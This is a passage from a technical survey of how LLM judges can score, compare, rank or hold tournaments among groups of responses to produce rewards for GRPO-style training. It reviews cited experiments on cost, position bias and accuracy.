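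In less extreme cases, discarding the size of the differences may do little harm. Yu trained controllers in four simulated environments, either on error-free comparisons or with GRPO on the exact rewards, and found no significant difference in any. But results varied so much between runs that only LunarLander provided good evidence that the two were equivalent.

### Finer scores from a single call

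If coarse scores are the main weakness of absolute scoring, a developer can address it without comparisons by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, as Wang and colleagues do. Two responses whose most likely score is 8 might then average 8.3 and 7.7, which breaks the tie while still needing only one call per response.

Wang and colleagues measured how well this averaging works on RewardBench, a dataset in which one response to each prompt is known to be better. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 per cent of pairs, and the average score was higher for the better response in 72 per cent of those ties. With Llama-3.1-8B, 35 per cent of pairs tied, and the average was higher for the better response in 69 per cent of them. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied on 20 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 24 per cent for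 Llama, so widening the scale was no substitute for averaging.

The table compares the judges' accuracy on RewardBench when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The figures for direct comparison also use probabilities and combine the results from showing the responses in both orders.

| Judge | Most likely score | Averaged score | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
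| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

With GPT-4o, averaging scores closed more than half of the gap between scoring and comparing. The three smaller judges were much better at scoring than at comparing. When they reasoned first, their accuracy at comparisons rose to between 63.9 and 74.2 per cent, but each still did worse than with averaged scores. Comparing all pairs with a small judge could therefore cost more than averaging its scores and produce a worse reward. These are all older models, and a small judge released in 2026 may be better at comparing.

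Averaging over the judge's score probabilities works less well if the judge reasons before it scores. Once it has argued for a score, it gives that score almost all the probability. Reasoning reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores from about 10 per cent of the scale to 4 per cent. With Llama, it reduced the accuracy of averaged scores from 79.3 to 72.7 per cent. A developer may therefore have to choose between a judge that reasons and one whose probabilities are informative.

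If a service doesn't provide the probabilities, a developer can ask for several scores and average them. In Landesberg's test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response raised GPT-5's accuracy at picking the best response from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. For a group of eight responses, this takes 40 calls, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once.

There is little evidence so far on how well averaged scores work as a training reward. *Judging the Judges* uses them in GRPO with two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, which score each response against a whole rubric. The reward is a weighted mean of the two judges' averages, with more weight on the judge whose probabilities are more concentrated. A model trained on this reward scored 0.330 on HealthBench, slightly below models trained with only one of the judges, which scored 0.338 and 0.339.

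The result improved to 0.364 when the system also ignored responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. With the same filter but whole-number scores, it was 0.295. This suggests that using the probabilities helps a lot, but small changes in the method had similarly large effects. For example, measuring each judge's confidence by the probability of its most likely score lowered the result from 0.336 to 0.214 on a subset of the benchmark, worse than the untrained model. Such large differences suggest that results vary a good deal from run to run.

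A test that directly compared averaged scores with win rates as training rewards would be more informative. *Voting with the Graph* used single whole-number scores from 1 to 10, which are especially prone to ties. Averaging would have made the scores finer for the same number of calls, and might have reduced the 3.2-point lead of win rates.

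## How far can the number of comparisons be cut?

Comparing every pair takes 28 judge calls for a group of eight responses and 120 for a group of 16. Many of these comparisons provide overlapping information. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, comparing A with C usually adds little.

A judge that never made a mistake could find the best of eight responses in seven comparisons and rank all eight in 16. The other 12 of the 28 possible comparisons only protect against errors. A design with fewer than 16 comparisons can't always recover the full order, even with a perfect judge, and such designs differ in which part of the order they leave undecided.

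### One response as the reference

The simplest way to cut the number of comparisons is to pick one response as the reference and compare all the others with it. This takes G − 1 comparisons, or seven for a group of eight. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says this reduces the number of calls from the order of G² to the order of G, and traces the method to *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model for creative writing in Chinese.

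Their system picks the reference at random from each group. The judge reads the reference and one other response, writes a critique, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The other response earns +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 if it doesn't. If the judge votes more than once, the response must win every vote to earn +1. These rewards serve directly as advantages, without GRPO's subtraction of the mean or division by the standard deviation.

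The reference comes from the current group, so it improves along with the model. The developers first considered using a strong response from an earlier step, but rejected this because the model would soon surpass it.

The drawback is that responses on the same side of the reference get the same score. Suppose the third-best of eight responses is the reference. The best two get +1 and the other five get −1, although some of those five are much better than others. A randomly chosen reference has a one-in-three chance of falling between any two other responses, so on average it separates 7 of the 21 pairs among the other seven.

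A very good or very bad reference separates even fewer. *Writing-Zero* discards a group if its mean reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6. In a group of 16, this happens when at least 13 rewards have the same sign. If the judge is consistent and the reference counts as −1, as the paper's formula implies, it discards the group whenever the reference is among the four best or three worst responses, which would be 7 groups in 16. The 15 calls per group then become about 27 per usable group, which is still less than a quarter of the 120 calls for all pairs.

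Requiring a response to win every vote also biases the rewards downwards. If a response is exactly as good as the reference and each of two votes is a coin toss, it wins both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.5. The paper leaves open whether a split vote should count as 0 instead.

On the developers' own writing test, the model's score rose from 1.23 before training to 3.84. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward model that scored responses one at a time, reached 2.83, and the model trained this way wrote about seven times as much text explaining the merits of its own work. A second vote doubled the number of judge calls but raised the score only to 3.86. None of these runs compared all pairs, so they don't show how much quality was lost by using a single reference.

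### References from outside the group

A reference can also come from another model or a human writer. The developer obtains it once per prompt and reuses it throughout training. Each of the G responses needs one comparison, which can start as soon as that response is ready.

An outside reference stops being informative once the model always beats it. If every response wins, all the rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update. When each response beats the reference with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G verdicts are the same is

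p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of beating the reference | Groups of eight in which all verdicts agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 66.3% |
| 99% | 92.3% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a reference that the model beats 5 per cent of the time wastes as many groups as one it beats 95 per cent of the time.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, tested references of different quality by training a 7-billion-parameter model on long writing tasks, mostly with proximal policy optimization. The model scored 83.71 on WritingBench before training. After training, it scored 86.80 with references it wrote itself, 86.98 with references from the stronger model Qwen-Plus, and 86.15 with references from DeepSeek-R1. When the reference was the best available response to each prompt, the score fell to 82.51, below the starting point.

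The paper reports that the self-written references soon stopped helping because the model won nearly every comparison. But the final score was only 0.18 points below the score with Qwen-Plus, less than the standard deviation of 0.23 over repeated evaluations. In this experiment, a reference that was too strong hurt the final score far more than one that was too weak.

Lei and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each prompt several references ranked by quality. Training starts with the weakest, which is usually close to what the model can already write, and moves to the next when the model beats it. This schedule raised the average score over three writing benchmarks to 84.49, compared with 83.41 for the same references without it.

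Their judge compares each pair in only one order, with the model's response always second. This halves the number of calls, but makes it harder for the model's response to win because judges often favour the first response. In GRPO, this handicap would largely cancel out if it affected every response in a group equally.

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) selects opponents for comparison from stored responses by several outside models. It gives each model a chess-style rating, updates the rating of the model in training after each batch, and favours opponents whose ratings are close to that model's. All the responses in a group are compared with the same stored response, so judging still takes one call per response.

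After 500 steps, this method had a win rate of 51.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training against one fixed opponent gave 46.5 to 51.2 per cent with three fairly strong opponents, but only 37.6 per cent with a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter one. That low result is consistent with saturation. The case for changing opponents is less clear, because training against the best fixed opponent gave the same win rate, and training against any of the three strong ones gave slightly higher scores on MT-Bench. Changing opponents did better on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, with 38.0 per cent against 35.8 for the best of the three.

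A judge's probabilities can preserve some of the difference between two responses that both beat the reference answer. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the reward is the judge's probability that the response is better than a fixed reference answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. This probability approaches 1 as the response improves, so further improvement adds little reward. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it discourages the model from over-optimising on prompts it already handles well.

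They don't use GRPO, which would undo much of this effect by dividing by the standard deviation.

### One opponent each

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, use even fewer comparisons to train role-playing models. Their system splits the group into random pairs, so a group of eight needs four comparisons. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which makes eight calls, the same number as absolute scoring.

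If the judge picks the same winner both times, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. If it picks different winners, both responses drop out of the update. This removes many pairs that are too close for the judge to separate, but it also wastes the judge calls and rollouts used on them.

With random pairing and a perfect judge, a response's chance of winning equals its win rate against the rest of the group. Random pairing therefore favours no particular kind of response, but it adds a lot of noise. The fourth-best of eight responses would beat four of its seven possible opponents, so whether training makes it more or less likely depends on which one it is paired with. The second-best gets a negative reward one time in seven, when it is paired with the best.

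The same eight calls could instead compare each response with two different opponents, judging each pair in only one order. A response's result would then depend less on which opponents it happened to get, but there would be no check for position bias.

### Counting the matches in a tournament

A knockout tournament makes more comparisons among the responses that keep winning. With m responses and w winners in each match, the first round has G/m matches. Each round leaves w/m of the responses, so the number of matches shrinks by that factor each time:

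calls = G/m + (G/m)(w/m) + (G/m)(w/m)² + …

This geometric series stops when the planned number of finalists, F, remains. There is a quicker way to find the total. Every match removes m − w responses, and the tournament has to remove G − F, so M repeats take

calls = M × (G − F)/(m − w)

If eight responses are matched two at a time, the rounds have 4, 2 and 1 matches, for a total of seven calls, or (8 − 1)/(2 − 1). If they are matched four at a time and two advance from each match, the first round has two matches and leaves four responses. One more match picks the two finalists, for a total of three calls, or (8 − 2)/(4 − 2).

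The number of calls in a knockout grows in proportion to the group size. One knockout with matches of two takes 15 calls for 16 responses and 63 for 64, while comparing all pairs takes 120 and 2,016.

Larger matches reduce the number of judge calls more than the number of times the judge reads a response. Seven matches of two involve 14 readings, and three matches of four involve 12. When responses are long and the judge writes only the winners' names, the two tournaments should use similar numbers of tokens.

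A single knockout leaves much of the order undecided. In a group of eight with matches of two, the four first-round losers all get the same result after one match each. One of them could be the second-best response, if it met the best.

When matches have four responses and two winners, the second-best response advances, since at most one response in its match can be better. But the tournament ends with two tied finalists, so it never ranks the best above the second-best. The third-best is eliminated in the first round if its match includes both of the top two, which also happens one time in seven.

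### Five schemes in *ArenaRL*

Zhang and colleagues compare five ways of ranking eight agent trajectories for travel planning. In all five, the judge sees each pair in both orders and scores both trajectories each time, and the system adds the scores from the two orders.

- **Single reference.** The model writes one response by always choosing its most likely next token, and the judge compares the other seven with it. The system ranks them by the scores they receive in these comparisons, so two responses that both beat the reference can still get different ranks.
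- **Swiss system.** There are three rounds of four matches. Nobody drops out, and responses with the same number of wins meet each other.
- **Double elimination.** A response drops out after its second defeat, and the first matchups are random.
- **Seeded single elimination.** Seven comparisons with a reference produce a provisional ranking. The best then meets the worst, the second-best meets the second-worst, and so on in a knockout.
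- **All pairs.** The judge compares every response with the other seven.

To rank responses that left the knockout in the same round, the system adds up each response's scores from all its comparisons, so seeded elimination produces a full order. It then turns the ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst.

The last column of the table gives the trained models' average win rate against stored reference answers on five kinds of travel task. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate was 16.4 per cent.

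| Scheme | Comparisons for G = 8 | Calls in both orders | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

The paper gives the number of comparisons in the Swiss system as N log N, where N is the group size. For eight responses that would be 24, but three rounds of four matches make only 12. The formula should be (N/2) log₂ N.

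Seeded elimination came within 0.4 points of comparing all pairs while using half the comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. It takes 28 calls when each pair is judged in both orders, the same number as comparing all pairs in one order. They didn't test all pairs in one order, so their results don't show which design is better for a developer limited to 28 calls.

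The seeded knockout could also reuse earlier verdicts. The judge has already compared the reference with every possible opponent, but the published procedure repeats these comparisons when the reference meets those opponents in the knockout. Reusing the results would save one to three of the 14 comparisons, depending on how far the reference advances.

The differences between the schemes are small for a test of 250 prompts, 50 for each kind of task. At a win rate of about 30 per cent, the standard error of a single result is roughly three points, before allowing for differences between training runs. The gap between seeded elimination and all pairs is far smaller than that, and even the 4.7-point gap between seeded elimination and the single reference could be due to chance. The improvement of all five schemes over the starting model is much less likely to be due to chance.

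Results also varied by task. Seeded elimination beat all pairs by 3.6 points on searches for nearby places and by 2.8 on one-day trips, but lost by 6.4 on route planning. The paper suggests that seeding filters out noise, but it didn't test single elimination without seeding, so it's unclear how much seeding contributed.

In the main experiments, with groups of 16, seeded elimination reached a mean win rate of 41.8 per cent on the travel tasks. GRPO with absolute scores reached 16.4 per cent, the same as before training. Only the comparison judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so the difference cannot be attributed to the tournament alone. On writing tasks, which have no tool calls, the difference was smaller: seeded elimination averaged 80.3 over three benchmarks and GRPO averaged 73.6.

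A later paper, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), keeps the seeded knockout but tries to learn more from each comparison. The judge picks a winner and names the steps that contributed most to the victory. Those steps receive up to twice the trajectory's normal advantage, with more weight on steps named in later rounds, against stronger opponents. The number of comparisons stays the same, but the judge has to write more in each one.

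### Repeated tournaments in *Tournament-GRPO*

Yang and colleagues run the tournament M times on each group to reduce the effect of random pairings. They shuffle the responses before every round, and the judge sees the two responses in each match in only one order. They add up each response's wins, rescale the totals so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then add the format reward.

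The table gives Deep Research Bench scores for a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight. One epoch ends at step 600, and the second result is from step 1,100.

| Design | Calls | Readings | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Matches of two, M = 1 | 7 | 14 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Matches of two, M = 2 | 14 | 28 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Matches of two, M = 3 | 21 | 42 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
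| Matches of two, M = 4 | 28 | 56 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Matches of two, M = 8 | 56 | 112 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Matches of four, M = 1 | 3 | 12 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Matches of four, M = 2 | 6 | 24 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Matches of four, M = 3 | 9 | 36 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Matches of four, M = 4 | 12 | 48 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Matches of four, M = 8 | 24 | 96 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

After one epoch, running a tournament with matches of two three times scored 52.28 with 21 judge calls, six points more than comparing all 28 pairs. After two epochs, a single tournament with matches of four scored 53.14 with three calls, compared with 50.57 for all pairs. The judge also read less than a quarter as many responses in that tournament as in all pairs, counting repeat readings.

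The highest score in the table, 55.09, came from eight repeats with matches of four. This design takes slightly fewer calls than comparing all pairs but 71 per cent more readings, so it would probably use more input tokens when reports are long. The paper's abstract gives its lead over the strongest baseline as 4.52 points, but that is its lead over all pairs. GDPO with per-criterion scores did slightly better than all pairs after two epochs, at 50.71, so the lead over the strongest baseline is 4.38 points.

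More repeats did not reliably help. With matches of two, M = 3 was the best setting after one epoch and the worst after two. With matches of four, M = 8 went from worst to best. Yang and colleagues suggest that sharp two-way eliminations suit early training, when the responses differ widely, and that larger matches suit later training. But the two match sizes had similar average scores at both points. After one epoch, matches of two averaged 47.8 and matches of four averaged 46.5. After two epochs, the averages were 52.0 and 51.6.

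Some evidence suggests that more repeats help in longer training. At step 1,600, training with matches of two scored 51.91 with one repeat, 54.46 with four and 55.34 with eight. But four and eight repeats took 28 and 56 calls, so they saved none compared with judging all pairs.

There is stronger evidence that even one small tournament can beat absolute scoring. Yang and colleagues also tested matches of four with a smaller model and with a different judge. In all three set-ups, and after both epochs, a single tournament beat GRPO with per-criterion scores by 2.3 to 11.9 points. The tournament took three calls, while per-criterion scoring took 40 to 56 per group. The comparison judge may have seen more of each rollout, which would make the test less fair.

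### Can fewer comparisons really beat all pairs?

Each result in the table comes from one training run, so it is hard to tell whether one design is better than another or just did better by chance. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since the paper reports about 1,700 to 3,600 GPU-hours per run.

The ten tournament designs give a rough idea of how much results vary. They averaged 47.1 after one epoch, with a standard deviation of 3.9, and 51.8 after two, with a standard deviation of 3.1. All-pairs comparison scored 0.9 points below the tournament average after one epoch and 1.2 points below it after two, both differences of less than one standard deviation.

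Choosing the best of ten designs after seeing the results also exaggerates its lead. If all ten were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the highest would usually be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is about six points after one epoch and nearly five after two. The best designs were 5.1 and 3.3 points above the average, so chance could explain their lead. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between the designs, but the variation has no clear pattern. For example, three repeats with matches of four gave one of the worst results in the main runs, but the best of four results when the smaller model had trained for two epochs.

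Tournaments look better when the models are scored by Qwen3-30B, which was not the judge during training. It gave the model trained on all pairs 35.3 after one epoch, while the four models trained with matches of four, repeated one to four times, scored between 38.8 and 42.7. But all four are compared with the same single all-pairs run, which would come last one time in five even if the five designs were equally good.

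On HealthBench-Professional, the scores were almost the same. Comparing all pairs gave 51.7, and matches of two, repeated one to four times, gave between 51.1 and 52.5. Together, the results suggest that tournaments can do as well as comparing all pairs while using fewer calls, but they don't establish that tournaments are better.

A single knockout may give worse results because the judge makes errors. If the judge prefers the best of eight responses in 80 per cent of that response's matches, and its errors are independent, the best response loses in the first round 20 per cent of the time and gets a negative advantage. The table shows how often the best response would get a negative advantage with more comparisons, if every rollout earned the format reward.

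| Design | Calls | Best response gets a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 knockout | 7 | 20.0% |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 10.4% |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 5.8% |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 4.6% |
| All pairs | 28 | 3.3% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats, and comparing all pairs is slightly safer for the same number of calls. If tournaments do train better models, the reason must be something other than greater accuracy.

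One possibility is the size of the rewards. Win rates from all pairs are evenly spaced, but points from a knockout favour the winner heavily. With a perfect judge and many random draws, the average points would give these advantages:

| Response | All pairs | Matches of two | Matches of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +1.53 | +2.32 | +1.62 |
| 2nd | +1.09 | +0.61 | +1.62 |
| 3rd | +0.65 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
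| 4th | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 5th | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6th | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7th | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| Worst | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

Tournaments therefore mostly reinforce the best one or two responses and make smaller distinctions among the weak ones. This could help if the best response in a group is worth learning from and the others are mostly ordinary. It could also do harm, because if the judge wrongly favours a response, training will reinforce that response more strongly. Zhang and colleagues convert their tournament results into evenly spaced ranks, so this explanation wouldn't apply to their method.

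The order of the responses in the prompt could also matter. Yang and colleagues describe shuffling for tournaments but not for all pairs. If the system lists each pair in the order in which it generated the responses, the first response appears first in all seven of its comparisons and the last response never does. A judge that prefers the first position would then favor the first response and penalize the last every time, and comparing them with more opponents would not average out the error.

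A developer could test the explanation based on reward size without extra judge calls. The judge runs at temperature zero, where it always chooses its most likely output, so it should usually give the same verdict when it sees the same pair in the same order. The 28 verdicts from all pairs are therefore nearly enough to work out who would win any knockout with matches of two. The system could simulate many draws and use the average points as the reward. If this trained a better model than win rates from the same 28 verdicts, over several runs of each, the advantage would come from how the system turns verdicts into rewards. Matches of four would still need their own calls, because the judge may choose differently when it sees four reports together than when it sees them two at a time.

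## Can one call rank the whole group?

A developer can show the judge all eight responses in a group at once and ask it to rank them, whereas each match in a tournament shows only part of the group. Ranking the whole group takes one call and eight readings, compared with 28 calls and 56 readings to judge every pair in one order. But each response is judged only once, from one position in the prompt and alongside the same seven others.

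### From an order to rewards

The system labels each response and sends all of them to the judge in one request, along with the original prompt. The judge returns a rank for each label, and the system converts the ranks to rewards.

Ties need a rule, because responses to the same prompt are often equally good and a forced order would add noise. Jia and colleagues tell the judge to give similar responses the same rank unless one is clearly better. Each response then scores

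score = (b + c/2) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of responses in the ranking, b is the number below this one, and c is the number tied with it. This equals the win rate the response would have if the judge compared every pair and always agreed with its own ranking.

The system ranks only the responses with correct final answers. Suppose five of eight responses pass the answer check, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, then D, then E. The system converts this ranking into scores, which always average 0.5. It subtracts 0.5 from each score to get a ranking reward, then adds 1 for the correct answer. Incorrect responses get 0.

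| Response | Below it | Tied with it | Score | Ranking reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.58 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.125 | 1.125 | +0.90 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.125 | 1.125 | +0.90 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | +0.23 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| Each incorrect response | | | | | 0 | −1.13 |

E gets a negative advantage even though its answer is correct. The ranking rewards add up to zero, so the group's mean reward equals the share of correct answers, here 0.625. A correct response alone in last place always gets 0.5, so training discourages it whenever more than half the group is correct. When all eight are correct, the ranking determines the whole update.

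Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, train agents that control robots and smart toys. Their rule gives tied responses the average of the places they occupy, which looks different but produces the same scores. B and C occupy second and third place, so each counts as 2.5th and scores (5 − 2.5)/4 = 0.625. Several judges each rank the same eight candidates in one call. The system discards invalid rankings, averages the scores from the rest, and ranks the candidates again by those averages.

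The spacing of the rewards seems to matter little. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of converting ranks to rewards, and the trained models' scores on the paper's main measure ranged only from 53.2 to 54.7 per cent, with the win-rate formula doing best. Another conversion, based on 1 divided by the rank, gives five responses without ties rewards of about 1, 0.38, 0.17, 0.06 and 0. It favours the winner at least as heavily as a knockout does, so the result is some evidence against the idea that tournaments do well because they give the winner a large reward.

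### Joint ranking against separate scores

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, with eight rollouts per problem. All the runs in the table rewarded correct final answers. Two of them added a judge, gpt-oss-20b, which either gave each response a separate score from 0 to 1 or ranked the correct responses together. The last column counts a correct answer only if the reasoning supports it.

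| Training reward | Correct answers | Correct answers with supporting reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer check only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer check and separate scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer check and group ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Adding a judge that scored each response separately raised the average by 4.9 points, and switching to group ranking raised it by another 2.4. Ranking beat separate scoring by 7.0 points on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, and by 3.8 on another mathematics benchmark, but the difference on the other three was between −0.2 and +1.2. The five benchmarks had 2,500 questions in total, so each average has a standard error of just under one point, before allowing for differences between training runs.

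Besides differing in format, the two judging prompts also differed in content, since only the ranking prompt included the correct answer. When responses were scored separately, incorrect ones also received scores, so a wrong answer with plausible reasoning could still earn a substantial reward.

In the paper's consistency test, the judge evaluated the same responses to 500 prompts four times. The mean variance of a response's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with ranking, so the typical fluctuation fell from about 0.16 to 0.13. Part of this fall may occur simply because responses with wrong answers always get a ranking reward of zero. If the average includes those responses and they made up 38 per cent of the total, they would account for the entire reduction in variance even if ranking were no steadier on the others.

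### What one call saves

Jia and colleagues say that ranking needs less judge computation than separate scoring, but they give no timings or token counts. One call replaces up to eight, which supports their claim. Leaving out incorrect responses reduces computation further, but a system that scores responses separately could do that too.

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports judging times for GRPO fine-tuning of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with eight prompts per step and eight images per prompt. Generating the images and updating the model took 41.8 seconds per step. Judging added 1.8 seconds with one ranking call per group, and 39.4 seconds when the judge compared every pair in both orders. Pairwise judging required 56 times as many calls but took only about 22 times as long, presumably because each call contained two images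 instead of eight.

With text, the prompt can become too long. Yang and colleagues allow research reports of up to 18,000 tokens, so a group of eight could take up 144,000 tokens and a group of 16 could take up 288,000, while a pair needs at most 36,000.

OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool for training agents, uses a judge that reads the whole group in one call and gives each trajectory a score from 0 to 1, with an explanation. These scores serve directly as rewards, so they keep the size of the gaps between trajectories, which a ranking discards. In the documentation's example, three attempts at a joke about computers get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. When the trajectories begin with the same text, RULER sends that text only once to shorten the prompt.

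OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight because very large ones "can confuse the judge", though its documentation gives no measurements of the size at which this starts. OpenPipe reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed those trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. It also recommends a setting that drops a group from training if its judge call fails. One failed call then discards every rollout in the group, whereas a failed pairwise call loses one of the 28 comparisons in a group of eight.

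### The order of the responses

A single ranking call shows each response in only one position, so position bias can't average out as it partly does when the judge compares all pairs in varying order.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of image order on 128 groups of eight images, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Showing the same images in a different order changed the top-ranked image in 62.5 per cent of groups. In 89 per cent of groups, at least one image's advantage changed sign, so training would have pushed the model towards that image under one order and away from it under the other.

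Shuffling the responses before each call stops the judge from favouring the first-generated response throughout training, but position still adds noise. To reduce this noise, Chang and colleagues made eight calls per group, rotating the images so that each appeared once in every position, and averaged the results. After averaging, a new order changed the top image in 25.0 per cent of groups. This method takes as many calls as absolute scoring, but the judge reads 64 images, slightly more than when comparing every pair once.

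### When a weak response changes the winner

Replacing the worst response in a group with an equally poor one shouldn't change the order of the others, but in group ranking it can, because the judge sees all the responses at once.

Chang and colleagues show this with images. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B picked image A out of three. When they added a fourth image, made for a different prompt, the model picked B instead. The same model rated the fourth image 1.1 out of 10 on its own and ranked it below both A and B in direct comparisons.

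To find out how common this is, they took 300 prompts, each with the three images that people had ranked highest, and added up to fifty different weak images one at a time. Across five judges, the winner changed depending on the weak image in 34 to 46 per cent of sets. Noise in the judges' choices explains some of these changes, so they repeated the test with fifty near-identical copies of one weak image. The winner then varied in only 9 to 18 per cent of sets. The difference between the two tests was 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on the judge.

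A set counts here if any of the fifty additions changes the winner, so the chance that a single addition changes it is lower. Adding one weak image changed the winner about as often as adding a plain grey square.

The effect also appeared in GRPO groups. The researchers kept seven images and replaced the eighth with other images that lost to all seven. Swapping these weak images changed the judge's favourite among the other seven in more groups than swapping near-identical copies did, a difference of 17.6 percentage points. Averaging over eight shuffled orders reduced the difference only to 11.8 points.

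### A pairwise reward that avoids the problem

Chang and colleagues propose **Swap-Pair**, which shows the judge two images at a time. It compares every pair in both orders and uses the judge's probabilities, not just its choices. Suppose the judge gives X an 80 per cent chance of being better than Y when X comes first, and 40 per cent when X comes second. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are +1.39 and −0.41, which add up to +0.98, so X wins. Counting votes would give a tie, because the judge chose X once and Y once. Adding the log-odds also cancels any constant preference for the first position.

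Each image's reward is its win rate, so replacing an image that loses every comparison with another that also loses every comparison doesn't change the other images' rewards.

This takes 56 calls per group of eight. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model's image scored higher than the original model's on HPSv2.1, an automatic measure of human preference.

| Reward | Calls per group | Readings per group | Prompts won |
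|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 8 | 8 | 56.2% |
| One group ranking | 1 | 8 | 55.0% |
| Group ranking averaged over eight orders | 8 | 64 | 62.1% |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 42 | 60.4% |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 56 | 62.6% |
| All pairs, both orders, votes | 56 | 112 | 63.2% |
| All pairs, both orders, summed log-odds (Swap-Pair) | 56 | 112 | 66.4% |

These are averages over 16 training runs per reward, far more than most comparisons of judging designs use. Scores from runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of five to six points, so a single run of each could easily have put the designs in a different order. With 16 runs, the standard error of a difference is about two points, so Swap-Pair's 11.4-point lead over one group ranking is much larger than chance would plausibly produce.

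A single ranking did no better than absolute scores, but it needed only an eighth of the calls. Averaging eight rankings did almost as well as comparing all pairs in one order, with 8 calls instead of 28. The one-order pairwise run always showed the earlier-generated image first, so the first image in a group received an average reward of 0.625 and the last only 0.376. Shuffling might have reduced this bias.

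Longer training did not make up for the weaker reward. After 600 steps and 7.3 GPU-hours, the model trained on single rankings won 58.6 per cent of prompts, still below Swap-Pair's result after 200 steps and 4.5 GPU-hours.

### Evidence from text

All these training results concern images, and the effect on text judges may be smaller or larger. In a check on VL-RewardBench, which contains text answers to questions about images, Chang and colleagues found that weak responses could change the winner. In Yu's LunarLander test, however, ranking a whole group of text descriptions was nearly as accurate as comparing pairs.

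Training experiments on text give group ranking modest support at best. In *Voting with the Graph*, group ranking's Arena-Hard result fell between those of absolute scores and win rates. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software and tried a judge that scored every trajectory in a group from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. Early runs showed no clear improvement, so they did not tune it further and kept pairwise comparisons. These raised the share of problems solved from 31.0 to 33.2 per cent but made training take 20 per cent longer than with software tests alone.

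Ranking can also be less reliable on harder questions. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge ranked anonymous explanations for different answers to a question. On questions where correct answers were rarest, it ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than the reverse. The link between rarity and poor ranking persisted when every set contained two correct and six wrong answers, so the proportion of correct answers in the set doesn't explain it. A GRPO reward based on such rankings would push the model towards wrong answers on the hardest questions. Jia and colleagues avoid this by checking the answers before ranking, but open-ended tasks have no such check.

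Training a model specifically to rank groups may help. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains one that reads all the responses together and outputs their order. Its training data rank correct responses above incorrect ones, but the order within each class comes mainly from a model that scores responses separately, so the ranker may learn that model's mistakes.

Little is known about how many text responses a judge can rank well in one call. *R-WoM* (2025) varies how many possible actions a judge compares for an agent that operates a computer. The judge helps choose the agent's next action, and no model is trained. With all three Claude models tested, comparing three actions worked better than comparing two. Because these groups are so small, the results don't show whether accuracy falls when a judge ranks 8 or 16 long responses.

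## Can a cheaper judge replace an expensive one?

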